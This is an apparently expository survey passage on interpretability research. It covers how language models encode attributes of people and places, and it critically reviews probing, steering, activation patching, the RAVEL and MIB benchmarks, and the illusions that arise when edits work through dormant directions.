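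On 100 held-out people or places per attribute, the rank correlation in Llama-2-13B was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the easiest of these to steer, even though it was the hardest to read. Longitude was fairly easy to read but the hardest to steer. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because an elevation can rise or fall in the right direction even if the starting value was badly encoded, whereas longitude wraps around at 180 degrees.

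The edits also changed answers to questions about other attributes. Shifting along a birth-year direction changed the model's answer for the year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The table gives averages over all the attributes tested.

| Model | Effect on the intended attribute | Effect on other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

(It is hard to reconcile the average of 0.85 with the individual results for population and longitude, so the researchers may have calculated the two sets of figures differently.)

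In the smaller model, a "birth year" edit affects other numbers almost as much as birth years. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the attributes in this model share general directions for "small" and "large", which it converts into years, meters or inhabitants depending on the question, and that the larger model has more specific directions. They haven't tested this. Some side effects may be correct. If Popper had been born in 1957, he would probably have died later than he did, so editing his birth year should change both dates in the model's answers.

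### Carrying a change from one question to another

If the vector at a name encodes each attribute separately from the question, a change recorded during one question should also work in another. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, tested this with pairs of names. In one example, they replaced SLIB, a software library, with JDeveloper, a programming tool. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle and its programming language is Java. They recorded how the replacement changed the vectors halfway through the model in questions about the programming language, then added this change to the vectors in a question about SLIB's developer. They compared the effect with that of naming JDeveloper in the developer question.

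The comparison uses the log probability of one answer minus that of the other. Suppose the real replacement shifts the developer question towards Oracle by 5 and the language question towards Oracle by 1. Both questions share a shift of 3 towards Oracle. Beyond that, the developer question moves another 2 towards Oracle, and the language question moves 2 towards the language answer. Only these shifts of 2 reflect the model picking out the right attribute for each question.

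In Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the transferred change removed 45% and 49% of the error from predicting no shift. For Gemma-2-2B, the figure was 22%, but it rose to between 58% and 68% in later tests, when the researchers restored the marker that normally opens Gemma's input. In the small models, however, it was mainly the shared shift that carried over. In the small Llama model, the error in the question-specific part was 11.4% larger than if one had predicted no shift.

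This result is evidence against the simple view that the later layers look up a separate code for each attribute. But it comes from small models and obscure facts. In most cases these models gave the scored answers almost no chance of being the next words, with typical combined probabilities between about one in 40,000 and one in 250 million. This suggests that the models often didn't know the attributes, in which case they could hardly pass them on.

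### Was Ronaldo born before Messi?

In all of these experiments, the prompt asks for the attribute that the researchers edit or transfer. The experiments can show that the model uses an encoding to state a fact, but a model could do this without being able to use the fact for anything else. To test whether it also reasons with the encoding, researchers need to ask a question that doesn't name the attribute but whose answer depends on it.

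In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They included only people and places whose attributes the model could state correctly. With the best of ten wordings, the model correctly answered about 75% of questions comparing birth or death years, but only 56% of those comparing latitudes, where guessing would give 50%. So the model often fails to compare two numbers that it can state separately.

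Like Heinzerling and Inui, the researchers used partial least squares to find directions that predict each attribute, with an R² above 0.8 for all three. They then shifted the vector at the last token of the second person's name along the leading direction, leaving the first person's vector unchanged. For birth and death years, this changed the model's answer clearly more often than a shift in a random direction did. The difference was smaller for latitude, as expected if the model was mostly guessing. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers. Results for birth years were similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, though Qwen's best score on the comparisons was only 58%.

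El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts both years from a linear subspace and then uses them to answer. Their measure is too weak to establish this, because it counts every changed answer, regardless of whether the edit moved the year earlier or later. Suppose the question is whether Ronaldo was born before Messi. If an edit moves Messi's birth year from 1987 to 2020, the answer should stay "yes". It should become "no" only if the edit moves his birth year to before 1985. An edit that damaged the vector, or that made "no" more likely regardless of the years, would also score well.

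The comparison with random directions rules out only some of this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every direction the model uses, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A shift along the direction for an unrelated attribute would be a harder baseline. Reporting yes and no answers separately for shifts to earlier and later years would also help.

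### From a city's position to its country

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, set out to supply the causal evidence that was missing from Gurnee and Tegmark's probing results. They worked with GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and a similar-sized model called DeBERTa-v2. They fitted a probe for latitude and longitude to the vectors of city names, then changed the vectors in small steps so that the probe's error went down:

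new vector = old vector − gradient of the probe's error

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Subtracting it moves the decoded position closer to the city's true position, and adding it moves the position away.

Their first test used a classifier they trained to name the city's country from the model's last layer. It became more accurate when they sharpened the position and less accurate when they degraded it, while random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's final answer. Because the classifier isn't part of the model, this test shows only that the edit reaches the last layer, not that the model uses it.

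In the second test, GPT-Neo predicted the next word after a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". The researchers edited the layer 12 vector at the end of the name in 80 steps.

| Change after the edit | Position sharpened | Position degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country ranked first | +0.2 points | −50 points |
| Correct country in the top five | +0.4 points | −70 points |
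| Average score of the correct token | +0.01 | −9.25 |

Chen, Gan and colleagues suggest that sharpening hardly helps because the model was already doing about as well as it could, and they take the collapse as evidence that the model uses spatial information. But the two edits differ in size. With a linear probe and squared errors, each step multiplies the probe's error by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.95 in one direction and 1.05 in the other, 80 steps reduce an error of 500 km to about 8 km or increase it to about 25,000 km, which is more than the distance between any two points on Earth. A vector pushed that far is probably unlike any the model normally produces, so the model's answers could collapse whatever the direction encodes. The researchers report no random edits of the same size for this test.

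Even a successful edit wouldn't show that the model infers the country from the coordinates. A latitude probe can score well by combining features for countries, as the earlier comparison between maps and country membership showed. Moving a vector along such a probe's direction would change those features directly, and so change the answer.

### Two steps through an unnamed person

Some questions require the model to find an attribute and then look up a fact about it. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, although the prompt doesn't mention Lennon. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 questions of this kind. They removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

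To see what a vector encodes, researchers use the technique from *Patchscopes* and insert it into another prompt that makes the model name and describe an entity. Vectors at the word "Imagine" typically produce Lennon in early layers, and vectors at the final word produce Ono in later ones. Blocking the final position from attending to "Imagine" often changed the answer, mostly when the blocked layers were in the middle of the network. We would expect this order of layers if the model first finds Lennon and then uses him to find Ono.

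It also suggests why models fail on questions even when they can produce both facts separately. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in a second run of the same prompt, so that more layers could process it. The last two columns of the table give the share of failures that at least one choice of layers corrected.

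| Model (layers) | Average layer where Lennon first appears at "Imagine" | Average layer where Ono first appears at the last word | Failures fixed by patching "Imagine" | Failures fixed by patching the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
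| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

(Lennon and Ono stand here for the intermediate and final answers of all the questions, and the layers are averages over questions that the model answered correctly.)

These percentages are upper limits. A model with 32 layers has 496 ways to move a vector from a later layer to an earlier one, and with so many attempts some will succeed by luck. LLaMA 3 8B finds the intermediate person later when it fails (layer 11.9 on average) than when it answers correctly (layer 8.9), but LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B find the person slightly earlier when they fail.

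The results are good evidence that models retrieve one attribute and then use it to retrieve another. They don't show that the first attribute has a linear form, because the decoding method uses the model's own nonlinear layers. The experiments also don't test whether replacing Lennon with another singer makes the model name that singer's spouse.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made that kind of replacement in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To trace how it gets there, the researchers built a substitute for the MLPs out of 30 million learned units called features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or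 capital cities. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer.

In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The diagram also shows a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Since the diagram describes the substitute model, the researchers checked it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged, and the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

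To replace Texas with California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas and never asked for a state. A two-step calculation predicts this answer when only the intermediate attribute changes, and a damaged vector would be very unlikely to produce it. Replacements with places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed stronger edits.

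This is much more specific than counting changed answers, and it is the clearest of these cases of a model reasoning with an encoded attribute of a place. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from their successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. A strong enough edit to the state can override that path, so the answer "Sacramento" doesn't show how much the ordinary answer, "Austin", depends on Texas.

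## Accurate probes that do not steer, and edits that change too much

A probe can predict birth years from a direction that has no effect on the model's answers. *Pretty Linear Liars* shows that this happens in Llama-2-7B and that regression without a penalty tends to cause it.

### Why regression favors quiet directions

The explanation uses principal components. People's coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated, as in the earlier latitude example, so regression can choose each weight separately. Let z be a person's coordinate along one direction and f the person's birth year, both measured from their averages. With n people, minimizing the ridge objective, the sum of (wz − f)² plus λw², gives

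w = covariance of z and f ÷ (variance of z + λ/n)

Suppose the model uses a direction along which activations have variance 4 and covariance 1 with birth year. A linear probe fitted without a penalty gives this direction a weight of 1/4 = 0.25. Activations barely vary along another direction, with variance 0.0001, and by chance their covariance with birth year is also 0.0001. The probe gives that direction a weight of 1, four times as large.

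Such a chance covariance is common. Its typical size is the standard deviation of z times that of f, divided by √n. With 10,000 people, a standard deviation of 0.01 for z, and birth years scaled to a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 100 = 0.0001. If the standard deviation of z were even smaller, the chance covariance would shrink in proportion to it, but the variance would shrink with its square, so the weight would be even larger.

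This does little harm to the predictions, because a typical person's coordinate along the useful direction is about 2, which contributes 0.5 to the readout, while the silent direction contributes about 0.01. But steering depends on the direction of the weight vector, and the silent direction makes up 94% of that vector's squared length.

The effect appears when a swap replaces one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Suppose the two people differ by 4 along the useful direction and by 0.02 along the silent one. The swap then moves the useful coordinate by only 0.24, or 6% of the difference, and the silent coordinate by 0.96.

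If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 1 ÷ 4.1 = 0.244 and 0.0001 ÷ 0.1001 = 0.001. The probe then points almost exactly along the useful direction, and a swap transfers nearly all of the difference of 4.

As the ridge penalty λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and birth year, so a direction unrelated to birth year gets no weight, however much the activations vary along it. In that limit, ridge regression finds the leading direction of partial least squares, the method Heinzerling and Inui used for steering.

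### Swapping birth years in Llama-2-7B

To test this, the researchers used 8,000 prompts that consist of a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They took the layer 8 vector at the last token of each name and swapped its component along one direction between people, for instance giving someone born in the 1920s the component of someone born in the 1980s. The model's next token is the decade digit. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, and measured the squared difference between this average and the other person's decade digit.

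The researchers compared an unpenalized probe and a ridge probe with a direction from distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent until swaps along it have the intended effect, so it optimizes steering rather than prediction. The R² values below are calculated from the published squared errors, using the fact that they scaled the birth years to variance 1.

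| Direction | R² on the people used for fitting | Loss after the swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.93 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.75 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.31 | 6.4 | 0° |

Without any edit, the loss is also 13.7. The unpenalized probe gives the best predictions of the three, but swapping along its direction does not lower the loss. The DAS direction steers best, although it gives the worst predictions. The unpenalized probe's direction is almost at right angles to the DAS direction, whereas the ridge direction is 26.3° from it and accounts for about 80% of its squared length.

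Even the better directions give only partial control. If we take square roots, the typical error falls from 3.7 decades without an edit to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS.

Testing on held-out people would have shown that the unpenalized probe was the worse one here. When the researchers fitted the probes to 80% of the people, R² on the rest was about 0.62 without a penalty and 0.72 with one. But a researcher who had only the unpenalized probe might well have been satisfied with 0.62.

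In a second experiment, testing on held-out data did not reveal that a probe would fail to steer the model. The experiment used a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, the network has to track the probability of each state, and the right answer after any edit can be calculated exactly. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe's squared error was 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe, yet edits based on the unpenalized probe had virtually no effect. When the probes were fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. Since this dataset was complete, sampling noise can't explain the covariance between that direction and the probe's target. Some directions evidently contain information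 about the hidden state that the network doesn't use.

The evidence that the unpenalized probe fails is stronger than the evidence that ridge regression fixes the problem. The researchers tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest loss after swaps, so they used intervention results to select the ridge probe. They don't report how well a Llama probe would steer if λ were chosen by prediction error, as Gurnee and Tegmark chose it. The study also covers only one attribute in one language model.

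People vary little along the unpenalized direction, so a typical swap along it moves the vector only about a thirteenth as far as a swap along the ridge direction. The result therefore shows that ordinary differences between people along the unpenalized direction don't affect the answer, though a much larger change might.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

An edit that changes the intended answer may change others too, as when Heinzerling and Inui's edits to birth years also changed the year of death. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to measure this. It covers six attributes of cities, five of Nobel laureates, and properties of verbs, objects and occupations. For Llama-2-7B, they kept 800 cities and 600 laureates that the model answers questions about accurately.

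Each test swaps part of one entity's vector for the same part of another's. Suppose a researcher has found a subspace (a set of directions) that is supposed to encode the continent. While the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the values in that subspace of Paris's vector with those from Tokyo's vector, taken from a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". With the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50%, with an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near zero.

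DAS, which here finds a whole subspace, optimizes only the Cause score. Huang and colleagues introduced a multi-task version that also trains the subspace to leave the other answers unchanged. The table shows the results for cities that neither method saw in training.

| Attribute swapped | DAS, Cause | DAS, Iso | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
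| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Latitude | 63% | 53% | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 57% | 50% | 46% | 93% |
| Time zone | 74% | 71% | 62% | 93% |

With ordinary DAS, a swap meant to change the country usually succeeds, but it also disrupts 70% of the answers about other attributes. Multi-task training prevents most of this damage, but fewer of the intended changes succeed. For most attributes, the best results came from large subspaces, with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, although the multi-task method still did well with about 4% of the dimensions.

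Subspaces from probes did much worse. A linear classifier on layer 7 identified the continent of 96% of held-out cities. But when Huang and colleagues swapped the subspace that a probing method found for continents at layer 16, the answer changed to the other city's continent only 21% of the time. Averaged over the six attributes, the probing method scored 49%, no better than leaving the vector unchanged.

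As with Popper's dates, some of the side effects are arguably correct, since a Paris in Japan would also be in Asia. *RAVEL* counts them as failures because it tests whether a method can separate the attributes. Most of the time zones also begin with a continent's name, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so the time zone and continent attributes overlap in wording.

Latitude and longitude are a clearer case, since neither implies the other, but swapping one also tended to change the other, and multi-task training didn't fully separate them. The high Iso scores in the table don't show this because they average over five other attributes. The model may encode location along axes other than latitude and longitude, as Modell's results for US places suggest, or it may use the same directions for large and small numbers in both. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

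The results for Nobel laureates suggest that dates are hard to edit. For laureates outside the training data, multi-task DAS changed the field of the prize in 58% of swaps but produced the other person's birth year in only 2%. The choice of subspace can't be the whole problem, because a swap based on principal components produced the right birth year only 2.3% of the time, even though it was broad enough to disrupt about 69% of the other answers. Swaps at a single token and layer can apparently shift the decade, as in *Pretty Linear Liars*, without transferring the exact year.

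### Later results on the benchmark

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second neural network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and selects both the subspace and the tokens to edit. In Llama 3 8B, it averaged 84.7% over the five types of entity, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. Most of this gain came from cities and verbs, and the two methods scored almost the same on laureates.

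A method this powerful can score well without finding how the model encodes attributes. The second network could learn to make an edit only when the prompt asks about the target attribute, which would give high Cause and Iso scores without separating the attributes. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the prompt's question from the network. They also found that the best version usually takes the attribute from the last token of one name and writes it into the second-to-last token of the other. When they required the network to treat the two names alike, the average score fell to 76.9%, mainly because of verbs, though the score for cities rose slightly.

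*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the tests on continent, country and language. Half of the questions in these tests are about the swapped attribute and half are about another, so an edit that changes nothing again scores about 50%. At the best layer in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, DAS scored 83–85% for continents, 70% for languages and only 64–67% for countries. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of many features, most of them inactive, did no better overall than selecting individual coordinates of the vector.

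DAS was still ahead in November 2026. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) beat most other published methods on these tests but scored below DAS in all six comparisons. Nonlinear methods, which aren't restricted to straight directions, may do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from them on the part of *MIB* that includes these tests. The improvements could mean that attributes lie partly along curves, or just that more flexible methods are better at producing the desired output.

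### Edits that create a new pathway

A swap can even produce exactly the right answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals the input, and the input affects the output only through the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second number could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

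The inputs 3 and 7 have hidden numbers (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Suppose an edit swaps the value from the second input into the first along the direction that combines the first two coordinates equally. The difference of 4 in the first coordinate is split between the two, so each goes up by 2. This gives (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. That is the same output as if the edit had replaced the stored 3 with a 7, even though the third number is still 3. The edit got its information about the input from the disconnected first coordinate and changed the output through the dormant second one.

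One can detect the illusion by removing the disconnected part of the direction. Swapping only the dormant coordinate between the two inputs does nothing, because that coordinate is 0 for both.

The conditions for this illusion are common inside MLPs, which have many more hidden units than outputs. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden values feed into 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the hidden values of MLPs in GPT-2 XL to make the model complete facts wrongly, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The swaps had a strong effect, which disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. Replacing all of an MLP's hidden values with those from the other prompt also had a negligible effect, which would be unexpected if the MLP carried the fact. In a different task, they found an effective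 direction even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers.

It's debatable whether to call such a direction an illusion. In the tiny network, rotating the coordinates can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input. An MLP might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, since nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair.

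Most edits to the attributes of people and places change the residual stream, where the risk is lower. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found no part of the residual stream after layer 8 that is unused by all later components. All later processing at a token also starts from the residual stream at that token. Using DAS on the residual stream, they found a direction whose effect survived the same checks.

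The agreement between the ridge probe and DAS gives the birth-year experiment some further protection against the illusion. A dormant direction doesn't vary with birth year, so regression gives it almost no weight, and a probe is unlikely to find the combination that the illusion needs. DAS could have found such a combination, but most of its direction coincides with the ridge probe's. *Pretty Linear Liars* also points out that its swaps copy values that another person's vector really has. That isn't enough by itself, because the swap in the tiny network does the same and still produces hidden numbers that never occur naturally.

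### When one layer isn't enough

Reading or editing a vector at one layer assumes that this vector contains everything the later computation uses from the name. The patching experiment by Hochman and colleagues is evidence against this assumption. The experiment left another person's vectors in the early layers and inserted the finished vector in all the later ones. This restored the right answer in only about 56% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Qwen3 8B.

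This edit is nearly ideal. It replaces the whole vector rather than one direction, and it does so at every layer from the chosen one onward, so later layers can't restore the old value. Because even this edit fails in 44% of cases, the failure of a smaller edit at one layer is weak evidence that the researcher chose the wrong direction.

When Hochman and colleagues inserted the finished vector at every layer, Llama still failed in 37% of cases and Qwen in 63%, so the other person's vectors in the early layers aren't the only obstacle. The models also seem to need the versions of the vector that normally occur in the early layers. In half of Llama's cases, later tokens had to take information from the name at one or more of the layers that compute the fact. About 15% of the computations in both models needed such a transfer as early as the first layer, presumably before the attribute had been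 worked out. In those cases, later tokens may receive the person's identity and help to find the attribute.

The finished vector does matter. When the researchers let the computation run normally up to that point and then replaced the vector with another person's, the right answer disappeared in more than 99% of cases.

Hernandez and colleagues had more success with edits at a single layer, but they picked the best layer for each relation. Their prompts also put the relation after the name, while most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts put it first. This may explain part of the difference.

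Redundancy also makes facts harder to remove by editing. In Llama, a second set of layers could also produce the answer, finishing at layer 13.9 on average, about nine layers after the usual set. For 35% of prompts, the researchers could combine the early steps of one set with the later steps of the other. An edit that erases an attribute in the early layers might therefore leave the model able to compute it again, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the erased encoding.

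A successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. ROME rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, and it works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to changing the hidden values along one direction, and that this change stops working without the part of the direction that is causally disconnected from the model's output. They conclude that ROME can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit can work at any step the computation has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored.
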